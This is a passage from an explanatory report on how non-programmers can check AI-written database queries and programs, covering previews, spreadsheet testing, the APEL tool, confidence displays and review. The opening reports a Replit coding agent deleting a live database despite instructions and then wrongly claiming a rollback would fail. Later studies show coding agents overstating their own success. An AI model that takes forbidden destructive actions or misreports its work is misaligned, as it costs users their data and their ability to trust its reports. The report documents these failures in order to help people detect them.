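The promoter can throw away a wrong report, but she may not be able to recover records that a program has deleted. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application by prompting an AI coding agent made by the company Replit. He described in public posts how the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies, despite instructions to make no more changes without permission. The agent then told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

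A written instruction did not protect Lemkin's data, and the agent's statement about recovery was wrong. Instructions also failed, less seriously, for Kumar and colleagues. When they gave a single agent instructions for both planning and editing, it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while it was supposed to be planning. They solved this by building a separate planning agent without editing tools.

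A trial run gives similar protection. The program runs on a copy of the data, or inside a database transaction, which keeps the changes provisional until someone confirms them. For a spreadsheet, the user can save a copy and let the agent work on that.

The trial run should produce a list of the affected records. Suppose the promoter asks an agent to delete singers who have stopped performing, and its program selects everyone with no recorded concerts. A list naming Chloe and Elena is much more useful than a message that two records will be deleted, because the promoter knows that Elena signed with her last week and hasn't had time to perform. When a program edits values, the list should show the old and new values side by side. If the list has thousands of rows, she can look at the number of changes, the largest ones and a small random sample. The list needs to come from the program that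 will make the changes, because a separate query may select different records.

Undo is the last protection, and it works only if someone has set it up beforehand. The promoter should know where her backups are and should have restored one to a spare copy at least once. Even then, going back to last night's backup loses the bookings that came in this morning. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an agent that runs a smart home and wrongly unlocks the front door or turns on the stove. Restoring the previous version of the code would not reverse the damage. For actions like these, the user needs to see and approve the exact action before it runs.

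### Evidence that suits the person and the task

Wang and colleagues argue that agents should choose what to show according to the user and the task. For a data pipeline, that might be a short document that lists the main steps and says how the program handled missing values. For a web page, it would be the page itself, so the user can judge the design at a glance. The usual alternative in software is a set of automated tests, but when an AI system writes both the program and the tests, the user also has to check whether the tests reflect what she wanted.

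The idea is older than current agents. In *Co-audit*, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) listed several things that affect what kind of checking people need, including how easy an error is to see, how much harm it would do and how much the user knows. The same formula error may be harmless in a quick exploration and disastrous in a major business decision. They doubted that any single checking tool would suit every field.

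Both papers present arguments but no tests. Wang and colleagues ask how much information users can take in before their judgement suffers. The proposal also depends on the agent to select the evidence that matters. If the agent hasn't accounted for singers without concerts, it may not show the number of singers. Without reading any code, the user can ask for the number of rows before and after each step that filters or combines tables, and for an example of any row that disappeared. For the promoter's first query, this would show that the number of singers fell from five to three and that Chloe was one of those dropped.

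## Testing rival programs on small examples

A preview shows a program's result on whatever data the database holds. A tester can instead make up the data, include awkward cases, and keep it small enough to work out the right answer by hand. Long before language models could write queries, researchers helped spreadsheet users test their work with chosen inputs.

### Ticking values in a spreadsheet

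Margaret Burnett, Gregg Rothermel and colleagues at Oregon State University began developing a method called "What You See Is What You Test" in the late 1990s. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011), the standard survey of the field, calls it the most mature approach to detecting errors for end-user programmers. Users need no knowledge of testing. Every spreadsheet cell with an untested formula has a red border. When the user ticks a value she judges to be right, the borders of that cell and the cells that fed into it turn towards blue.

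A value can be right even though only part of its formula has run. In *Testing Homogeneous Spreadsheet Grids*, Burnett, Sheretov and colleagues (2002) give the example of a teacher whose formula calculates the course grade differently depending on whether a student's final exam mark is higher than the midterm mark. If she ticks the grade of a student who did worse in the final, the cell's border turns purple rather than blue, because only part of the formula has been tested. To turn it blue, she has to change the marks so that the final is higher, and tick the new grade if it is right. In a class of 500 she would have to tick hundreds of copies of the same formula, so the researchers let users select a block of cells and tick them all at once.

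A spreadsheet user who runs out of ideas for test values can press a button called "Help Me Test". *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology* (Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues, 2006) describes how the button searches for inputs that exercise untested parts of the spreadsheet. Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering*, a list of the group's experiments, includes a small study in which 12 people modified an existing spreadsheet. The six who had the button did much better than the other six. They tested with their own values first and used the button when they got stuck.

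Burnett's group reports that in early experiments on the whole method, people who used it tested their spreadsheets more fully and efficiently than people without it, and were more likely to correct the errors. But these experiments used the researchers' own spreadsheet program and did not require participants to build a spreadsheet. In *An empirical evaluation of a testing and debugging methodology for Excel*, Carver, Fisher and Rothermel (2006) had participants create spreadsheets in Excel. The method made no difference to how correct the spreadsheets were, although it reduced the effort and participants liked it very much.

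A completely blue spreadsheet can still be wrong, because blue means only that each part of each formula has contributed to some value the user approved. If a company's spreadsheet has no row for one of its costs, no red border will mark the omission.

### When people tick wrong values

The colours also depend on the user's judgement of each value. Ko and colleagues report that in several studies, 5% to 23% of these judgements were wrong, and that people were much more likely to approve a wrong value than to reject a right one.

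*An Empirical Study of Fault Localization for End-User Programmers* (Ruthruff, Burnett and Rothermel, 2005) gives figures for both kinds of mistake. Twenty students with no programming experience tested two spreadsheets, each with five planted errors, and could mark a value with a tick or a cross.

| Spreadsheet | Ticks that were wrong | Crosses that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 9.0% | 6.0% |
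| Payroll (harder) | 20.6% | 3.3% |

These are shares of the marks that participants placed. They are not detection rates, because they leave out any wrong value that a participant did not mark.

*Strategies and Behaviors of End-User Programmers with Interactive Fault Localization* (Prabhakararao, Cook and colleagues, 2003) helps to explain the imbalance. The researchers asked business students to think aloud as they worked. Five of the students had a version of the tool that responded to a cross by shading the cells most likely to have caused the wrong value. These five placed 241 ticks, 11 of them wrong, and no wrong crosses. They often ticked a value while saying that they weren't sure about it, but placed a cross only when they were certain. The researchers suggest that contradicting a computer's calculation felt like a serious step.

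Four wrong ticks misled three of the five students. One student ticked a faulty cell, so the tool shaded it no more darkly than the correct cells around it, and the student then needed more than six minutes to find the error. Another was so confused by the shading that he did nothing for almost seven minutes.

People are more reliable when they reject a value than when they accept one, so Ko and colleagues recommend that tools give rejections more weight. Ruthruff and colleagues describe versions in which two ticks cancel one cross. This weighting limits the damage from wrong ticks but does not help anyone judge a value. A payroll clerk who is shown only one figure, a deduction of $412.37, may not know whether it is right.

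### Asking which answer is right

A language model can produce many different programs for the same request. A tool can run them all on the same small input and ask the person which result is right. She only has to choose among the results, so she doesn't have to contradict the computer. An input on which the programs give different results is called a separating example.

Zhong and colleagues built such a tool, APEL, so that people who cannot read SQL could produce labels for training AI models. (The name is short for "Active Programming by Examples using a prior derived from a natural Language utterance".) For each question, it works as follows:

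1. Codex, an OpenAI model from 2021, writes 4,000 queries, using 200 prompts with different worked examples. The tool discards any query that does not run.
2. The tool runs the rest on 1,000 random databases and groups together the queries whose results always match. It keeps the 16 largest groups. Each group's share of the queries becomes its starting probability of being right.
3. The tool searches for a small database on which the likeliest groups give different results.
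4. A non-programmer, whom the researchers call an annotator, sees the question, the database and up to six different results, and chooses the right result or "none of the above".
5. The tool raises the probability of the groups that gave the chosen result and lowers the others. It then goes back to step 3, unless the annotator has answered three questions or one group has passed 90%.

Without the grouping in step 2, the tool might waste the annotator's time on two queries that differ only in their wording.

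### Two answers about cats and dogs

The seven records from the first section, three for students and four for pets, form a separating example for the cat-and-dog request.

| Student | Pets |
|---|---|
| Alice Jones | dog |
| Alice Smith | cat |
| Ben Okoro | cat, dog |

The wrong query returns Alice and Ben, and the right one returns only Ben. An annotator can see that neither of the two people named Alice has both animals, so she should choose "Ben". She doesn't need to know that the wrong query compares names, or even that either query exists.

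Suppose these are the only two groups of queries, and that 60% of Codex's queries were of the wrong kind and 40% of the right kind. Suppose also that the annotator picks the right result 85% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each group *s* after an answer *r*:

*p*(*s* | *r*) = *p*(*s*) × *p*(*r* | *s*) / Σ *p*(*s′*) × *p*(*r* | *s′*)

Here *p*(*s*) is the group's probability before the answer, and *p*(*r* | *s*) is the chance that the annotator would give this answer if that group were right. The sum below the line runs over all the groups and makes the new probabilities add up to 100%. If she chooses "Ben", the calculation is:

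- Right query: 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.34
- Wrong query: 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09
- New probability of the right query: 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.09) = 79%

A second answer in favour of the right query, perhaps on a different database, raises its probability to 96%:

(0.79 × 0.85) / (0.79 × 0.85 + 0.21 × 0.15) = 0.96

If she had mistakenly answered "Alice and Ben" to the first question, the probability of the right query would have fallen to 11%. A correct answer to the next question would have brought it back to 40%. The tool can recover from mistakes like this because it never rules out a query based on one answer.

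The 85% figure is close to what Zhong and colleagues initially assumed. They supposed that annotators know the answer 70% of the time and otherwise choose at random, which gives 85% when there are two options.

The calculation treats the second answer as independent evidence. If the annotator misunderstands the request, she may make the same mistake both times, and 96% will be too high. Asking someone else helps, unless the request is so vague that both people misread it the same way.

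### Finding a useful example

Most databases would be useless for this test, because the annotator's answer can show which query is right only if two students share a first name.

APEL measures how useful a database is by its expected information gain, the amount by which one answer should reduce the uncertainty about which query is right. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*)

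Entropy is zero when one group is certain to be right, and one bit when two groups are equally likely. The expected information gain of a database *i* is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability:

*IG*(*i*) = *H*(*p*) − Σ *p*(*r*) × *H*(*p* after answer *r*)

With probabilities of 60% and 40%, the entropy is 0.97 bits. On the database with two Alices, the annotator has a 43% chance of choosing "Ben" (the 0.34 and 0.09 from the calculation above), which would leave 0.74 bits, and a 57% chance of choosing "Alice and Ben", which would leave 0.49 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.60 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.38 bits. If she never made mistakes, the gain would be the full 0.97 bits. For a database without shared names, the gain is zero.

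An annotator's answer gives more information when the database separates the queries into more than two groups. Suppose that 50% of the queries compare first names, 30% compare student numbers, and 20% list everyone who has either a cat or a dog. On the database above, the "either" query returns Alice, Alice and Ben, so all three results differ. One answer from an annotator who never made mistakes would show which of the three is right, a gain of 1.49 bits. If the second Alice were called Clara, the first two queries would both return Ben. The answer could then only separate those two from the "either" query, and the gain would be 0.72 bits.

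The idea is older than Codex. In *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (2020), Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues applied it at Microsoft to tools that learn to transform data from a few examples the user supplies. They showed that the most informative question is the one whose answer the tool is least able to predict.

To find a good database, APEL generates many large random ones and keeps the one with the highest expected gain. It then deletes 5% of the records at a time, trying up to 20 deletions at each step to avoid losing information, until at most 30 records remain. Zhong and colleagues compared these small databases with the sample databases supplied with Spider, using a simulated annotator that never made mistakes. The annotator's answers led to the right query 86% of the time with one question about a sample database, 81% with one question about a small database, and 91% with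 questions about up to three small databases. But the sample databases had an average of 33,295 records, far too many for a person to read, while the small ones had about ten in total for each request.

Small databases can also confuse people if the values are random, and a record that puts the United States in Asia distracts them from the question. APEL therefore copies values from real data. It also tries not to give two people the same name if that never happens in the real data, because annotators found such cases odd. This precaution can hide the pet error. APEL allows repeated names if it cannot find an informative database otherwise, but it may first ask about a difference between other queries.

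### What eleven students achieved

Zhong and colleagues tested APEL on 240 questions from Spider with 11 university students who had never used SQL and were not studying computer science. The students watched a 12-minute video, then answered sets of 30 questions for $15 a set, plus a bonus for accuracy. On average, 2.5 students considered each question, and each student judged 1.84 databases of about eight records for it.

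| Difficulty | A right query among the candidates | Codex alone | Students using APEL | Original expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 91% | 78% | 83% | 93% |
| Medium | 91% | 65% | 80% | 78% |
| Hard | 92% | 43% | 73% | 63% |
| Extra hard | 69% | 36% | 47% | 50% |
| All | 88% | 59% | 75% | 75% |

The students' choices reduced the share of wrong queries from 41% to 25%. Codex's accuracy is out of date, but the result is still strong evidence that people who cannot read a query can help correct it. For 12% of the questions, none of the 16 candidates was correct, so no choice could have led to a correct query. For the rest, the process ended with a correct query about 85% of the time.

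The students' individual answers were right only 72% of the time. The tool did better by combining four or five answers per question with Codex's starting probabilities. It estimated each student's reliability from how often they agreed with Codex and with the other students, so it did not need to know the right answers. A person working alone on her own request would not have this help from other people.

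The method is also slow. The students took one to two hours for 30 questions, or two to four minutes each. With 2.5 students per question, each query took five to ten minutes of human time.

The students tied with the experts by using APEL, but this doesn't mean that they would match a careful expert today. Two of the researchers decided which queries were right by using APEL themselves, and corrected 61 of the 240 expert labels. The corresponding author of Spider endorsed the corrections. The experts had written their queries without APEL or help from a model, at a time when AI systems were so weak that Spider's creators favoured short, plausible queries that would be easier to learn. Codex also had expert-written queries for the same databases in its prompts.

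### Errors that the examples exposed

Several of the errors in the expert labels were omissions, which people rarely notice in a spreadsheet or an explanation. A separating example makes an omission much easier to see. For instance, one of the experts' queries drops singers without concerts. On a small database in which Chloe has no concerts, that query's result leaves her out, while the rival query's result lists her with a zero. The annotator can see the difference by comparing the results, without having to think of singers without concerts beforehand.

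The same applies to the experts' query that counts republics. On a database with one "Republic" and one "Federal Republic", that query returns 1 and a better one returns 2.

Ties were another source of error. For the question "Who is the youngest person?", the experts sorted the people by age and kept the first row:

```sql
SELECT name FROM people ORDER BY age LIMIT 1;
```

If Mia and Omar are both 19 and everyone else is older, this query returns only one of them. A rival query that looks for everyone with the lowest age returns both. Zhong and colleagues found that people preferred the second result. In ordinary use, a user who ran the first query would see one plausible name and have no reason to suspect that another was missing.

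APEL could not offer the right answer to one question with a faulty label. The question was about the oldest recording company, and the right answer is that the table does not hold enough information, as a student pointed out in the comment box.

### What small examples cannot settle

One question asked for "houses or apartments with more than 1 room", where "with more than 1 room" could describe both or only the apartments. The two readings give different results on a database with a one-room house. But the students had not written the request, so they could only guess which reading was meant, and some spent a long time guessing. The person who made the request would usually know, so such examples may work better against misread requests in ordinary use than in this study.

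Some questions required students to add 170,115 and 50,456, or to average eight nine-digit numbers. APEL counts the records in a database but doesn't account for how hard the arithmetic is, so a better search would choose round numbers.

APEL must invent people whose ages don't match their birthdays to distinguish a query that sorts people by birthday from one that sorts them by age. Such a case has no right answer, and the difference between the queries would not matter in real data.

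Some students found the work dull and said they would not want to do it again. They were paid to label other people's questions, and someone who needs the answer may be more patient. But that person may also be less willing to study an invented table when the real result is already on the screen.

On the extra hard questions, which need very complicated queries, only 47% of the final queries were right. For 31% of these questions, there was no right candidate to choose.

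**Errors that all the candidates share.** If every query leaves out singers without concerts, the queries agree on every database, so the tool has nothing to ask the user about. Choosing "none of the above" would not help, because it does not add a new query to the list. A newer model will presumably include a right candidate more often than Codex did. But if the model misinterprets a request, it may do so in the same way every time, and close agreement among the candidates would then look like evidence that they are right.

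Choosing between result tables tests only the results. Two programs that return the same results can differ in speed and in how easy they are to maintain, as Zhong and colleagues point out. One might also keep a copy of customers' records where strangers can read it, and the result tables would not show that.

### Other programs and newer models

Choosing between results works for any kind of program whose output people can judge. Zhong and colleagues also tried APEL on regular expressions, which are patterns for finding text, though only with simulated annotators. They mention that Lahiri and colleagues applied a similar method to Python functions in 2022, also without human annotators.

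*Choose, Don't Label* (2026) adapts the idea to image editing. A user wants to blur every face in her photos except her own, and supplies one edited photo as an example. Several programs fit it equally well. One blurs everyone but her, another everyone who isn't smiling, and a third everyone who isn't blonde. A tool called Socrates describes an imaginary photo that these programs would edit differently, such as one in which she isn't smiling and a stranger is, and asks her a multiple-choice question about it. The tool does not need to find or create the photo.

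*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) describes a more general method. As in APEL, a language model supplies the starting probabilities and the tool looks for the most informative input. The user then has to state the right output, which is harder than choosing one from a list. The paper proves an upper limit on how many informative questions the method needs, and this limit only doubles if the right program's starting probability falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. On CodeARC, a set of tasks in which an AI system has to work out a hidden program from its inputs and outputs, the method was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than a language model alone and needed up to 10.5 fewer examples. But the hidden program supplied the outputs, so they were always right. The method would probably help less if people supplied them, since the students who used APEL chose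 the wrong result more than a quarter of the time.

These are purpose-built tools, but a non-programmer can attempt something similar with an ordinary AI system. The concert promoter could make the same request in three separate conversations to get three queries that may differ. She could then ask for a made-up database of about ten records on which the queries return different results. She should work out the right answer on paper before looking at the results, so that a plausible wrong one doesn't influence her. The system also has to run the queries. If it only predicts what they would return, it may invent the results, as GPT-3.5 did for some students in the IntelliExplain study.

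No one knows how well this works without a special tool, and the three queries may all contain the same error. The promoter can partly make up for that by adding cases from her own experience, such as a singer who has never performed, two singers with the same name, or a cancelled concert. She knows whether a cancelled concert should count, so she can spot a mistake there even if all three queries agree.

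## Deciding what to check from a confidence display

Working through small test examples takes several minutes per query, so someone who asks an AI system dozens of questions a week can't check every answer this way. A confidence display should help her decide which answers to check. It adds a number, label or highlight to an output to show the system's estimate of how likely that output is to be right.

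### Where the figure comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software can combine the probabilities of the chosen tokens into one figure for the whole query, but the figure depends on how they are combined. If a query has 40 tokens, each with a probability of 98%, the average is 98%, but the product, which is the probability of the whole sequence, is about 45%.

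Neither number is the probability that the query is right. A model naming a new column can choose among many good names, so even a good one has a low probability. The pet query that compares first names could consist entirely of highly probable tokens. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) notes that some AI companies also block access to these probabilities.

A simpler method is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another is to make the same request several times and compare the results. If four of five attempts return the same rows, the confidence is 80%. APEL computed its starting probabilities this way. A third is to have a separate model, or the same one in a new conversation, read the request and the query and estimate the chance that they match. A display that shows "95%" could be using any of these methods.

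### Calibration and ranking

If it rains on 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, the forecasts are well calibrated. A confidence figure is well calibrated if it matches the share of outputs that are right in the same way. It ranks well if right outputs get higher figures than wrong ones. A display can do one without the other, as these three invented displays show for the same ten outputs:

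| Output | Correct? | Display A | Display B | Display C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 60% | 99% | 80% |
| 2 | Yes | 60% | 99% | 80% |
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 99% | 80% |
| 4 | Yes | 60% | 99% | 80% |
| 5 | Yes | 60% | 99% | 40% |
| 6 | Yes | 60% | 99% | 40% |
| 7 | No | 60% | 95% | 80% |
| 8 | No | 60% | 95% | 40% |
| 9 | No | 60% | 95% | 40% |
| 10 | No | 60% | 95% | 40% |

Display A is perfectly calibrated, because six of the ten outputs are right, but it doesn't help a user choose which to check. Display B ranks the outputs perfectly. A user who checks the four lowest figures will look at every error, but one who checks everything below 90% will check nothing. Display C is well calibrated and ranks the outputs fairly well. A user who checks the five outputs marked 40% will look at three of the four errors.

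Researchers usually measure ranking with a score called AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Display A scores 0.5, B scores 1 and C scores 0.71.

A developer who knows which past outputs were right can rescale Display B's figures so that they are calibrated too. Rescaling Display A's figures can't help anyone decide what to check, because they contain no information about which outputs are wrong.

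### How well the figures track correctness

Three studies measured ranking on questions from BIRD. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2025) compared several ways of calculating each figure. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) added separate checking models. Both used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, to write the queries. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) used the newer GPT-5.1. The table gives AUROC scores.

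| Source of the figure | Entezari Maleki and colleagues | Richardson | Venkat and Anjali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number the model states | 0.58–0.63 | 0.64 | – |
| Token probabilities | 0.72–0.83 | 0.67 | – |
| Agreement among attempts | 0.74–0.76 | 0.61–0.68 | 0.74 |
| Separate check by a model | – | 0.72–0.78 | 0.69 |

Most of these scores are close to Display C's. Scores like these can help a user decide what to check first, but many wrong answers will still have high scores. The first two studies reached different conclusions about agreement and token probabilities even though they used the same model and test, so the results depend on the choice of questions and the details of the method. The 0.83 came from a calculation that ignored tokens with no effect on the result, such as spaces and optional keywords.

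In Richardson's study, the best ranking score, 0.82, came from combining the judgements of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to make different mistakes. After rescaling, the combined figure was well calibrated, with an average error of about three percentage points. But only 45% of the queries were right. When the system answered only the 27% of questions it was most confident about, 24% of those answers were still wrong.

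The confidence figures that models give for their own work are the least reliable. After GPT-4o-mini reviewed and revised its queries, its average confidence was 97%, but only 47% of the queries were right. More recent models have the same problem with larger programming tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 difficult tasks, then had agents built on the same model estimate the probability that the work was correct. The average estimate for GPT-5.2-Codex was 73%, and it succeeded on 35% of the tasks. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 61% and 27%. The estimates barely distinguished successes from failures, with AUROC scores between 0.51 and 0.58.

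Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success helped somewhat. The share of failed tasks with an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a faulty change 85%, while the bug-hunting reviewer found the fault and gave it 25%. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the new prompt lowered the estimates about equally for good and bad work. Rescaling the original estimates improved their calibration more than the prompt did, but they remained just as poor at ranking good work above bad.

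Newer models may be better at predicting their own success, though there is no consistent trend. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success, although most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Ranking improved in later Claude models but not in later GPT or Llama models.

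Confidence figures can also be too high when code has faults that a user can't see on the screen, such as security flaws. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found that three models consistently overestimated the chance that their code was secure. It measured their confidence in four ways, including stated numbers and token probabilities. A high figure is therefore no reason to believe that, for example, a shop's customer records are safe from strangers.

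Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on thousands of single lines of code in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*. Only 52% of the lines with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests.

Agreement among attempts is the easiest of these figures for a user to understand. Venkat and Anjali made five attempts at each question and counted how many returned the same result as the answer shown to the user. Another language model judged whether the answers were right. The counts show what would happen if a user checked only the answers on which fewer than four attempts agreed:

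| | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,424 | 983 |
| Wrong answers | 249 | 73 |
| Answers she would check | 347 | 94 |
| Wrong answers among those | 142 | 33 |
| Wrong answers she would not check | 107 | 40 |

On BIRD, she would check 24% of the answers, and these would include 57% of the errors. On Spider, she would check 10% of the answers, including 45% of the errors. This is much better than choosing answers at random, but around half of the errors would go unchecked.

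Venkat and Anjali tested a product from the company they founded and found that it ranked answers worse than agreement alone did (0.59 against 0.74 on BIRD). The product combined agreement with several other checks into a single score. Much of the loss came from a penalty for unsupported remarks in the commentary around an answer, even though those remarks often didn't make the answer wrong. When they also put each Spider question to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from another company, and used its answer to break ties, the ranking improved from 0.75 to 0.80. A non-programmer can make the same comparison by putting her question to two AI systems.

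### What people do with a confidence display

The best-known experiment on confidence displays for code used highlights instead of an overall number. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks, each with a faulty AI-written program to correct in ten minutes. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on the least probable tokens, and one with highlights on the tokens that a programmer was most likely to change. To find this last set of tokens, the researchers had earlier asked nine other programmers to correct the same programs.

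| | No highlights | Least probable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

People were significantly faster when the display highlighted likely edits than when it highlighted the least probable tokens. Highlighting the least probable tokens gave no benefit over having no highlights. The differences in the number of tests passed could be due to chance. One program only needed an unnecessary "0" removed to pass all its tests. The likely-edit highlight marked the "0", while the probability highlights marked correct words such as `if` and `return`.

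The likely-edit method had the advantage of using other people's corrections to those exact programs, which an ordinary tool would not have. Even so, participants said the highlights showed them where to look but not what was wrong. They also disliked the idea of one score for the whole program. One participant said, "90 percent or 80 percent, I don't feel too much difference to me".

A non-programmer would get even less from a highlighted word of code. Highlights in a plain-language explanation might help her more. Yuan and colleagues' tool includes such highlights, but their small user test did not measure their effect separately.

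Experiments outside programming have had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI system's confidence helped people follow its advice when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which confidence figures helped people adjust their trust, but this was not enough to improve the decisions they made with the system. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI system more but did not make them better at finding its errors. Marking it on the relations in an answer made them follow fewer links and do fewer web searches, possibly because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

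No experiment seems to have had non-programmers use a confidence display to decide which AI-written queries or programs to check. Virk and Liu studied the most similar participants, but they tested explanations rather than confidence displays. We therefore don't know whether non-programmers would catch more errors if they saw a confidence figure, such as 70%, beside an answer.

### The person's own confidence

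A user also has to decide how far to trust her own feeling that an answer is right, and in one study, sounding satisfied was not a reliable sign of a correct answer. Ipeirotis and Zheng recorded people who knew SQL as they talked through 12 database tasks, with or without an AI query tool, and 11 recordings were clear enough to analyse. With the tool, people answered correctly on 57% of the tasks during which they made a positive remark, such as "looks good", and on 38% of the others. Without it, the figures were 65% and 67%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and some remarks were about a step in the work, not the final answer.

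People's own confusion may be a better signal. With the tool, people answered 31% of tasks correctly when they had expressed confusion and 67% when they had not. Without it, the figures were 57% and 88%. The results with the tool come from only four people, so they are very uncertain.

One task, counting the authors named Adam, shows why satisfaction is a poor guide. Four of the ten people with the AI tool submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted authors with the surname Adams. The query returned 39 instead of 21, an error that isn't apparent from the number alone.

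People's confidence can come from the AI system instead of from their own checks. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the system was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. Their confidence varied less with whether the system's advice was right. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of scientists who program, found that those who trusted the tool more were also more confident in their ability to evaluate its code (a correlation of 0.33). That confidence was almost unrelated to the number of ways they checked the code (0.05).

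### When a check is worth its cost

Spiess and colleagues suggest that a team could review high-confidence code lightly, review medium-confidence code carefully, and reject the rest. To set the threshold for "high", a user needs to know how much harm an error would do and how likely she is to catch it.

Let *c* be the probability that an output is right, *L* the loss if she uses a wrong one, *d* her detection rate and *k* the cost of a check. Without a check, her expected loss is (1 − *c*) × *L*. A check removes a share *d* of that loss, so it is worth making when

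*d* × (1 − *c*) × *L* > *k*

Suppose she catches half of all errors, a wrong answer would cost $5,000, and a check takes $50 worth of her time. She should check when 0.5 × (1 − *c*) × 5,000 is more than 50, which means when the confidence is below 98%. The table gives the threshold for other cases, with the same $50 check.

| Loss from an error | She catches 50% of errors | She catches 10% of errors |
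|---|---|---|
| $500 | Check below 80% | Never check |
| $5,000 | Check below 98% | Check below 90% |
| $50,000 | Check below 99.8% | Check below 99% |

Under the rule, someone who rarely catches errors should check less, because her checks achieve little. That doesn't make the answer safe to use. At 90% confidence and a possible loss of $5,000, the expected loss is about $500 whether or not she runs a check that almost never catches an error. She needs a better check, such as a test on made-up data or an hour with someone who reads SQL, or she should not use the answer for that decision.

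The calculation leaves out false alarms. If she wrongly flags 10% of correct answers and spends $200 investigating each one, the threshold in the main example falls from 98% to about 97%.

An overconfident figure leads to a much larger error. Suppose a tool shows 99% whenever at least four of five attempts agree. By the rule, a check would save $25 on average and cost $50, so she skips it. But in Venkat and Anjali's test on BIRD, about 10% of such answers were wrong. At that rate a check would save about $250, and skipping 100 such checks would leave her about $20,000 worse off. Even on Spider, where 4.5% were wrong, a check would save about $112, so at these stakes she should have checked every answer in both tests.

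She can test a display by recording how many answers with high confidence scores turn out to be wrong. The record has to be fairly long, because even if 50 answers in a row are right, the true error rate could still be almost 6%. To be 95% confident that it is below 2%, she would need about 150 answers without an error. Her ordinary checks miss half the errors, so someone who can read the code should do the checking for this test.

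### When every attempt misreads the request

Even a long and careful record may not cover intent errors, because someone who reads the code can't always tell what the user meant. Venkat and Anjali describe a system that searched a government organisation's records of hazardous materials. When asked how much water was used, it added up the weight of stored products that listed water as an ingredient. The organisation's experts defined usage as the amount the stores had issued, and the system answered correctly only after someone gave it that definition. Without it, five attempts could all have used the storage records, in which case the display would have shown 100%.

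A separate checking model can also miss such an error if it is given only the request and the database. It can catch a query that adds where it should average, but not one that departs from a definition nobody has written down. Richardson found that agreement was least informative on simple queries, where GPT-4o-mini was often "confidently and unanimously wrong", and that the checking model did better there. However, the test's reference queries already fixed what each question meant.

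The rule needs the probability that the answer is what the user wanted, which depends on whether the system understood her request and whether it then answered correctly. Suppose the display shows 99%, and this is accurate for the question as the system understood it. If the system misunderstands one in ten requests of that kind, the probability that she gets what she wanted is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. The display gives her no estimate of the 0.9, the probability that the system understood her.

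Low agreement can still be useful here, since attempts that interpret a vague word differently will often return different results. Even when agreement is high, she should check how the system interpreted words such as "used", "active" or "last year", which she can do by comparing the explanation with the note she wrote before asking.

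## Using AI reviewers and deciding what goes into use

An AI model can estimate the chance that a program is correct, and it can also write a review of the program. A review names particular faults that the user can follow up, and it can cover code she cannot preview or test. She still has to decide how much to trust a review that finds no faults and whether to put the program into use.

### A healthcare platform whose operator could not read its code

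*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator with no formal training in software engineering who used AI agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform helps staff with notes, scheduling and payroll, and in the background it controls access, makes backups and runs audits. The operator could not have built it alone, and she could not realistically read all its code. The researchers interviewed her twice in mid-2026 and, where they could, compared her account with six months of project records.

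The operator did not plan her way of working in advance. She added checks as things went wrong, until each change went through these steps:

1. The coding agent rereads a rulebook, which holds lessons from earlier mistakes, and the lists of unfinished tasks.
2. The operator describes what she wants. The agent proposes an approach, and she approves or revises it before the agent writes any code.
3. The agent's code has to pass the project's automated tests.
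4. A second agent reviews the code in a fresh context, meaning that it has not seen the conversation in which the first agent wrote it.
5. The change goes to staging, a private version of the platform where the operator can try it out.
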